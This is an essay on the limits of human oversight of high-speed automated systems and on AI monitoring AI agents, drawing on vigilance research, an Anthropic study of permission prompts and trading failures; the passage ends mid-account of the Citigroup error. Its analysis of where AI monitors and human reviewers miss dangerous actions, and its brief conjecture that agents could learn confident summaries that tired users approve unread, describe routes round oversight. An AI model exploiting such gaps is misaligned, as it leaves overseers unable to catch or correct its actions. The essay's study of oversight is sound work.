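# Human oversight of high-speed automated systems, and the use of AI to monitor AI

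## What human oversight needs in order to work

Human oversight of an automated system means supervision by people who can change what the system does. These systems range from fixed rules that lock a bank account after too many wrong passwords to AI agents, which work on a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. Companies and public bodies rely on human oversight as a safeguard in lending, hiring, medicine and welfare, and the European Union has written it into its AI law.

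A person in charge of an automated system can stop a harmful action only if they notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm happens. Automated systems now trade shares, buy advertising, suspend accounts and edit software so quickly, and in such quantity, that a person often can't do all of this for any given decision.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions an overseer must meet to reduce risk. The first is causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects, which someone who can only watch or whose stop button doesn't work lacks. The overseer also needs enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and the remedy, enough self-control to choose a course of action and carry it out, and the intention to reduce the risk. The overseer has to meet all four conditions under a deadline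 if the system is fast, and thousands of times a day if it is busy.

### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

With a "human in the loop", a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. In after-the-fact review, a person examines finished actions and can only correct them, reverse them or prevent later ones.

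The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are older than AI agents. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used them to sort robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that a human operator can override, and those that need no human at all. The report also counted some weapons with an override as fully autonomous, because supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop. A clerk who monitors an automated system on a dashboard can end up in the same position.

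People use "human in the loop" loosely. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, applies it to any AI system that includes human feedback or intervention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In machine learning, the human may only label training data. A company that advertises a human in the loop may therefore have nobody who can stop the system's actions. For preventing harm, the useful sense is the narrow one, in which a person must approve an action before it takes effect.

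Users of AI agents move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic reasonably takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many bad actions users failed to notice.

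A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. The check may be a person, a fixed rule or an AI model, and it can go wrong in two ways. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags or blocks, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. Because the two rates have different denominators, a gate can be right in most cases and still miss a large share of the harmful ones. For example, if a gate sees 1,000 harmless payments and 10 harmful ones, blocks 20 of the harmless payments and lets through 3 of the harmful ones, its false-positive rate is 2% and its miss rate is 30%, although it makes the right decision almost 98% of the time.

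### Delay

Suppose a fault makes a system do harm at a steady rate. Then:

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act)

The first three of these times add up to the review delay, the time between an action and a decision that could stop or reverse it. The fourth is the time the stop takes.

In a hypothetical example, an online shop's software starts paying refunds that customers never requested. It pays five a second at $40 each, so the shop loses $200 a second. The table compares relying on an on-call employee with relying on a preset limit that halts all refunds when they run far above their usual rate.

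| Step | Employee on call | Loss meanwhile | Preset limit | Loss meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 minutes | $24,000 | 2 seconds | $400 |
| Understand | 5 minutes | $60,000 | none | $0 |
| Decide | 2 minutes | $24,000 | none | $0 |
| Act | 1 minute | $12,000 | 1 second | $200 |
| Total | 10 minutes | $120,000 | 3 seconds | $600 |

Ten minutes would be a good response time for a person. A better stop button that cut the last step from a minute to five seconds would save $11,000, but the shop would still lose $109,000. Half of the money is lost while the employee is working out what has happened.

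For AI agents, that second step can be very long. An agent's record of its own work mixes plans, tool use and exchanges with other software. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce these records faster than people can meaningfully review them. In practice, an overseer may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan.

The preset limit is fast because somebody assessed the problem and decided what to do beforehand. But it will also halt legitimate refunds in the first week of January, when many of the shop's customers are returning Christmas presents, and it won't stop a fault that pays wrong refunds at an ordinary pace. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, raise the second problem about kill switches, which stop a system's activity at once, because somebody has to foresee and specify the triggering event, and an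 agent working in an unfamiliar situation may well produce an event that nobody foresaw.

The formula also assumes that the rate of harm stays constant. If the rate instead climbs steadily from zero because each error sets off others, total harm grows with the square of the delay. A team that takes twice as long to respond then faces four times the damage.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens, so no harm begins while they are deciding. But every harmless action has to wait for approval too. That delay hardly matters in some work, but a system that must answer within a fraction of a second can't wait for a person.

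### Volume

The number of people that full review requires is a simple division:

reviewers needed = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ working minutes per reviewer per day

If a system performs 200,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds reading each one, reading them all takes about 1,667 hours. At six productive hours per person, that requires about 278 people. This estimate assumes that the actions arrive evenly through the day, and it does not allow for holidays or second opinions.

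If the company hires 200 reviewers, they can review 144,000 actions a day at 30 seconds each. Either the queue grows by 56,000 actions a day, or the reviewers cut their time per action to under 22 seconds. Rushed review is harder to spot than a growing queue because approvals keep up with the actions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, argues more generally that when review capacity grows slowly and anyone can easily produce more material, review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity.

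The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar case in Poland, where the employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and managers in some offices discouraged or forbade overrides. The case therefore doesn't isolate the effect of volume, but it does show that formal authority is of little use to someone without the time to exercise it.

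The volume of requests that reviewers handle is easy to measure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work across company boundaries, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer at each level of risk. It also recommends tracking how long requests have been waiting for approval, how many are approved per hour, how long reviewers spend on each, and how many planted errors they catch. The last measure matters most, because the others can look normal even when reviewers approve requests without reading them.

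Hiring more staff will fix a shortage of reviewers, but it shortens delay only where a queue has built up. The understaffed company above would have 280,000 actions waiting after five days, nearly two days' work for its whole team, and more reviewers would clear that queue. They would not shorten the time one person needs to think. With 556 people instead of 278, each of the 200,000 actions would still take half a minute to read, and ten more employees on call at the online shop would not understand the refund fault ten times as fast.

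Many automated decisions run into neither limit. If a lender's software proposes 40 large loans a day and each needs 20 minutes of a person's attention, three people can review them all, and waiting until the afternoon does an applicant little harm. Human approval is a good control there, provided the reviewers know enough about lending and are free to say no.

### Reversibility

Late review can still help when somebody can undo the action. If the online shop can recover 90% of its mistaken refunds within a day, the employee's ten-minute delay costs it $12,000 instead of $120,000. The deadline for review is then the point when the refunds can no longer be recovered, rather than the moment of payment.

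Reversing an automated decision often undoes only part of its effect. EDPS gives the example of a system that selects people for arrest and search, where the police release some of them after a human assessment. Their release ends the detention but doesn't undo the arrest. Rolling back software can also be difficult because it requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. An agent that has taken consequential steps in the outside world may have left no such state.

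Reversibility is therefore a sensible basis for rationing human attention. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". It reserves human approval for certain checkpoints, including irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keeps people for those that are irreversible, high-impact or new.

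The remaining work depends on how many actions are irreversible. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a software tool) by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share of the 200,000 daily actions above were irreversible, 1,600 would need approval in advance, and 23 people could spend five minutes on each action.

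That figure is probably too optimistic for most businesses. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their work. At a company that sends payments or messages, a far larger share would be irreversible. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made the classifications. It also assessed each call in isolation, so it would miss a series of steps that are harmless individually but irreversible together.

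### The layered proposal

The proposed answer to these problems is to have AI systems do the monitoring while people oversee them. Emre Kazim argues for this in *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (SiliconANGLE, January 2026). In his version, the monitoring AI is independent of the system it monitors. People define the rules and the thresholds, which are the scores or limits at which a system must block, halt or pass a case to a person. The systems log their actions, which remain open to inspection and reversible. People also design the escalation process, which sends flagged cases to a person for a decision, and they answer for the outcome when a system fails.

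Kazim is co-founder and co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, and he recommends that firms invest in governance tools built for AI. The arithmetic mostly supports his argument, but his commercial interest is a reason to examine what he leaves out. He writes as if human review of fast systems could at best explain the damage afterwards, which is too strong where the damage can be reversed. He also gives no figure for how often AI monitors miss the problems they are meant to detect.

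The design addresses both limits. A monitor shortens detection, and a threshold set in advance means that people don't have to understand the problem and decide what to do during the emergency. Escalation reduces the number of actions that people must review. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 2,000 harmless actions out of 200,000, and 28 people could spend five minutes on each. Each flagged action would get ten times the attention, with a tenth of the staff. If harmful actions were rare, a few more people could handle the ones the monitor caught. But the reviewers would never see an action that the monitor had wrongly passed, so its miss rate limits how many harmful actions they can stop. Human review of an escalated case also takes minutes, during which the system must either hold the action back or be able to undo it.

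Singapore's regulator, IMDA, which has no product to sell, recommends much the same mixture of human approval and automated monitoring, including agents that monitor other agents. It also recommends a useful default, which is that the system should refuse the action when the human supervisors are unreachable.

Two objections are more fundamental than staffing. An AI monitor may share the faults it looks for. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that handing judgment to an AI carries the same risk of fabrication that the judgment was meant to contain. It may also be unclear whether responsibility lies with the firm that built the model, the supplier of the monitor, the company that deployed them both or the employee who cleared the case, a version of what Gardhouse and colleagues call the many-hands problem.

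## Why human reviewers approve actions they should stop

A reviewer who has five minutes for each action may still approve a harmful one. Staffing calculations leave this out because they are based on the assumption that every reviewed action is judged correctly. Psychologists have studied the problem since the 1940s, first with radar operators and later with pilots and plant operators. People who watch for a rare event for long enough start to miss it. They also defer to machines that are usually right, and they get into the habit of approving requests when the same kind keeps arriving.

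### Watching for rare events

In the Second World War, airborne radar observers watched for blips from German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Workload Transition*, a National Academies book, reports that they missed more of these signals as a watch went on, although they had extensive training and every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes the "Clock Test" Mackworth designed. People watched a 6-inch pointer move in single steps and had to spot the occasional double step.

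The task was simple, but as time went on people detected fewer double steps and took longer to respond to the ones they did detect. Psychologists call this pattern the vigilance decrement. According to Noyes's short history of the subject, Mackworth improved performance with shorter working periods, breaks and feedback. Amphetamines also helped for a while.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied this research to industrial plants, where operators increasingly watched computers do work they had once done by hand. She wrote that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore need an automatic alarm, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and an operator who has seen it work properly for months won't be checking. Plants traditionally made operators keep a log to hold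 their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

This matters most for a human on the loop. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 720 actions a day, at 30 seconds each, will see a harmful one about every 14 working days. The half-hour limit may not apply to monitoring an AI agent, since its activity is more varied than a clock hand's and may hold attention for longer. A human in the loop also has to respond to every request, which makes it harder to drift off completely. But approving a request takes only a click, and other mechanisms explain why people click when they shouldn't.

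### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it against other evidence. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment that measured this bias in 80 students using a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Over eight trials, 100 events on the map or gauges required a button press. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Skitka told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

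The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65%). Only one student resisted all six.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They knew it was fallible and still failed to check it. A notice reminding reviewers that "AI can make mistakes" is therefore unlikely to help much.

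The aid did improve performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Skitka notes that the aided students were almost exactly as accurate as the aid itself, which was 88% accurate counting both kinds of mistake. That is a good result for a tool that helps people do a job, but a reviewer whose accuracy simply tracks the machine's is a poor safeguard because they add little when the machine is wrong.

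Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system falsely signaled an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

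Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. If reviewers do the same, a written justification for an approval is weak evidence that the reviewer checked the action.

Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same association among students. But conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so the result gives employers little guidance.

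Skitka tested whether adding a second person reduces errors, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Pairs followed as many wrong instructions from the automated aid, and missed as many unannounced events, as students working alone. The second student also had arithmetic problems to do, much like a co-approver who has other work. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect either. Training that explained automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but it didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

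People who work with modern AI systems take similar shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a chatbot's fluent style or its use of citations as a sign of accuracy. They also describe experienced developers who assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People keep using these shortcuts because they save time and usually work.

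### Approving out of habit

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many routine requests for approval. It can affect even reviewers who don't trust the system. The requests interrupt work they want to finish, and "yes" is nearly always the right answer, so reading each request seems to gain them nothing. Mitchell and colleagues note that the user of an AI agent wants the task done but is also supposed to police how the agent does it.

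Many users avoid approval requests altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the tool's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Some of those rules allow any command, and many more allow anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. Sixty-two percent of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

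Automatic approval is sometimes sensible. A developer who has approved the same harmless test command 50 times learns nothing from a 51st request. But a broad approval rule also covers commands that the developer has never seen.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together. This would interrupt users less and give them more context for each decision, but the review would come too late to stop a payment or a permanent deletion. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors. Bainbridge thought a similar idea, making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, was a mistake because operators would stop trusting the computer. Planted errors should damage trust less if they are few and the organisation tells reviewers about each one afterwards.

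Approval fatigue might also affect how agents behave. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if a tired user's approval counts as a success, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny. They don't measure whether this possible feedback loop occurs in practice.

### Losing the skill to judge

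Even an attentive and sceptical reviewer needs to be able to recognise a bad action. People usually learn to do that by doing the work themselves, and automation takes that work away.

Bainbridge described why control-room operators struggle to take over from a computer. Knowledge becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it, and they develop it properly only by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is currently doing, and manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation and probably has a fault to deal with as well, so the job demands more skill than usual from someone who has had less practice. A reviewer who receives a single escalated case from an agent's long record is in much the same position.

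Bainbridge also saw that the damage could take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand and could rely on that experience, but their successors would not have it. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Evidence from pilots supports part of this account. Stephen Casner of NASA and his team tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the pilots' manual control and instrument scanning remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills tend to last, like riding a bike, while cognitive skills require a person to stop and think. Bainbridge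 had expected physical skills to fade too, and *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) offers some support for this. In that study, 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot.

Both studies are small, and they disagree about flying by hand. Casner's result is more worrying for people who review loans, contracts or software, because their work depends almost entirely on the kind of skill that faded. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, suggests that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may lose the feel for what a contract has strategically left out. This is plausible, but the article has no measurements to support it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, which at least addresses the cause.

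### The 1,053-tester study

In August 2026 Anthropic published an unusually direct test of human approval. The company was switching many Claude Code users from manual approval to "auto mode", in which an AI checks each action before it runs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. To compare the two, it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment built for the purpose and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

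Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command caused no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the AI check blocked 937 of them (89%).

Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, which is enough to work out the rest:

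| | AI check blocked | AI check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The AI check alone missed 116 dangerous commands (11.0%), while the tester alone missed 86.4%. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have missed 110 (10.4%). Adding the tester to the AI check would therefore have caught six more dangerous commands, but it would have interrupted somebody for every command.

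Testers did especially badly on the dangerous commands that the AI missed, blocking only 5% of them, compared with 15% of those it caught. If they had been equally likely to spot a dangerous command in both groups, they would have caught about 16 of the AI's 116 misses instead of six. Perhaps those commands looked less alarming to both people and software. Multiplying the two miss rates, as one might for unrelated safeguards, would therefore underestimate how many dangerous commands got past both. The combination might have done even worse in practice, because people who know that an AI has already checked a command have a reason to be less careful.

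The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different stages, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

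Fatigue also can't explain most of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so rest breaks that kept everyone at that early level would still have left most of the dangerous commands approved. Some testers may not have read the prompt, and others may have read it without understanding the danger. The published figures don't separate these two problems, although they would need quite different remedies.

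There are good reasons to be cautious about this study. Anthropic sells Claude Code, designed the AI check, and published the results in the post announcing that the check would become the default. The post also gives no false-positive rate for the experiment, which is a serious gap because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Knowing that someone was evaluating them probably made the testers more careful. But they had nothing of their own to lose and knew less about the files than developers know about their own projects, which probably made them more likely to miss a dangerous command. Someone whose customer database is about to be deleted has more reason to read the command and is more likely to recognise the database's name. The 13.6% figure therefore shouldn't be taken as the rate for developers in general. Still, to match the AI, developers on their own projects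 would need to block dangerous commands at more than six times the testers' rate.

The study also covered only one kind of prompt, a request to run a single command that was clearly dangerous when read by itself. It can't show how well people or AI judge a payment to an unfamiliar supplier, or a series of steps that become harmful only in combination.

Data from real use suggest the same thing, though they have weaknesses of their own. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The rates across all sessions, flagged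 or not, could be very different.

### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone does not support that interpretation, but Anthropic's experiment does.

The missing number is the base rate, the share of cases that are harmful before any check. Suppose that five of every 1,000 prompts are harmful. A perfect reviewer would block only those five and approve 99.5%, which is higher than the real figure. Suppose also that two other reviewers each reject 30 of the 1,000 prompts, but the first rejects all five harmful ones and the second rejects only harmless ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, although the first has a miss rate of zero and the second has a miss rate of 100%. Distinguishing them requires a test with known harmful cases, such as the 1,053-tester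 study, despite its faults.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work. Users see far fewer plans than permission prompts, and they can judge a plan against what they want, which they know better than any monitor does. A command, by contrast, may be a line of code whose effects are hard to work out even after careful reading. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

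This suggests that human attention is better spent on the aim and limits of a task than on each command, but the evidence is indirect. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they have changed their mind, so a 39% rejection rate doesn't mean that people catch dangerous plans. Anthropic's experiment did not swap a dangerous plan for a harmless one. Since an agent can depart from an approved plan, something still has to check its actions.

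Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a company's live services. Despite the 13.6% block rate, that advice can be right if such requests are rare and go to an engineer who knows the system and has time to read them. If the same engineer gets 50 in an afternoon, an approval will probably be much weaker evidence that the change is safe.

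## Trading: fast failures and automatic limits

Regulators investigate large trading failures and publish their findings, so finance has some of the best records of what happens when automated systems fail faster than people can respond. Markets also have several layers of automatic limits, many added after such failures.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that nobody had asked for, and Knight lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

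The fault began years earlier in Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, which sent each "parent" order to exchanges as smaller "child" orders. An old function of the router, Power Peg, used a running count of the shares traded to stop once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the count to an earlier point in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would never stop if anything switched it on.

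In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace the old Power Peg function, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated it. This was safe only if all eight servers had the new code, but the technician who installed it missed one. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

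When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. The 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had a net short position of $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't have and would need to buy them back. Other investors were affected too, because in 37 of the stocks Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

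At about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight began sending staff e-mails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the open, and nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including them in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the event.

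At the open, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account. The account mixed positions from several sources, including trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these positions had come from. In terms of the delay formula, detection was fast, and staff spent most of the 45 minutes understanding the problem and deciding what to do.

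Knight's main risk display, PMON, showed positions after the trades had happened but not the limits that applied to them, so the person watching had to know the limits already. It produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and it lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. It wasn't connected to the flow of orders, so it couldn't stop them. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block any orders, and Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion.

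The response made things worse. Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a major incident, so its technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to an earlier version is normal when new software malfunctions, but here the earlier version contained the fault, so customer orders arriving at those seven servers now activated Power Peg as well.

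Staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting SMARS from the market, even without knowing any of this. That would have interrupted service to customers, so an employee without clear instructions had a reason to hesitate. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

An automatic limit would have removed the need for that decision. Suppose Knight had set a limit of $100 million on unexplained positions and connected it to the router. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, the firm would have lost about $7 million before the limit stopped trading. At that morning's average speed, the limit would have triggered in about 40 seconds. If the fault had run ten times as fast, the limit would have triggered in four seconds and the loss would have been about the same. If the firm had relied on a person who needed ten minutes to respond,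 the faster fault would have caused ten times the loss.

Knight had used this kind of control in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

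The firm's compliance review had a similar gap. Staff mainly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so the review wouldn't find controls that were missing.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

The Knight failure came from broken software at one firm. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, even though most of the programs involved were apparently working as their owners intended.

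The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds an analysis of the trading records. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on an afternoon when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company was hedging, or protecting shares it owned against a fall in prices.

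It used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. A seller can overwhelm a busy market even when its sales are limited to a small share of volume, because high volume doesn't necessarily mean that many people want to buy and hold.

Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders buy those contracts and pass them back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, the program then sells 1,800, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared. High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell within fractions of a second, did trade contracts rapidly among themselves that afternoon. The program's sales could therefore raise volume, which led it to sell more.

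Stop orders created another loop. A stop order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a chosen level, so each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. Traders who bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares or funds also spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

The program sold some 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

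At that moment an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, paused the market for five seconds. The control, called Stop Logic, is designed to pause trading when a chain of stop orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the pause traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. It then restarted trading with an auction like the one that opens each day. Prices stabilised, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

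Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, but the pause didn't require anyone to do so. It broke the chain of sales and gave buyers' programs time to place orders. In its response to the official findings, CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses across the stock market. CME had an interest in presenting its own control as a success. The sequence of events supports its view, but we can't tell from one crash what would have happened without the pause.

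The pause also didn't stop share trading elsewhere. As the E-mini recovered, there were hardly any buyers for many individual stocks and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors, including some whose stop orders had sold their holdings automatically. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal, but waiting for the recovery didn't help anyone who had already sold at the bottom.

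Researchers still disagree about the causes. Official investigators treated the mutual fund's program as the trigger. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program never placed orders priced to trade immediately, which would make it a less likely cause. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite research by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They also cite Easley and co-authors, who found abnormal trading patterns in the hours before the crash, a sign that the market may already have been fragile. US authorities later prosecuted Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had placed large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. His orders may have contributed, but feedback between other traders' programs could still have played a part.

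Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change how they bought and sold in response to prices during the crash, which counts against the idea that they suddenly became reckless. But they usually bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, so they could add to a crash by trading as normal. Together, they and the slower market makers never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

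The study and the official findings also aren't independent of each other. The findings drew partly on an early version of the study, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Even a careful reviewer at any one firm might have approved its program. The mutual fund was hedging deliberately, and the high-frequency traders were following their usual strategies. The danger came from the combination, which no single firm could see in full.

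### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A mistake at Citigroup's London broker, unlike these two failures, tested a person who had to approve the harmful order itself. The trader saw hundreds of warnings and clicked through them. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated and fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give an almost minute-by-minute account.

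On a UK bank holiday, the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool that could have worked out the basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand. The form had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

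The trader did check the basket's size, but the field that normally showed its value was wrong. The price feed behind it was down and the software had substituted a price of minus 1, so the field showed minus 58,000,000, close enough to the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. This looks like the automation bias of pilots who trust one instrument and ignore the others, except that the faulty reading also confirmed what the trader already believed.

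At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. They included "hard blocks", which a trader can't override, and "soft blocks", which a trader can. The trader could continue without scrolling through the list. The basket had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on its total value, but that warning was at the bottom of the list and showed only that the total couldn't be found because market data was missing. The trader overrode the soft blocks. A final confirmation box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

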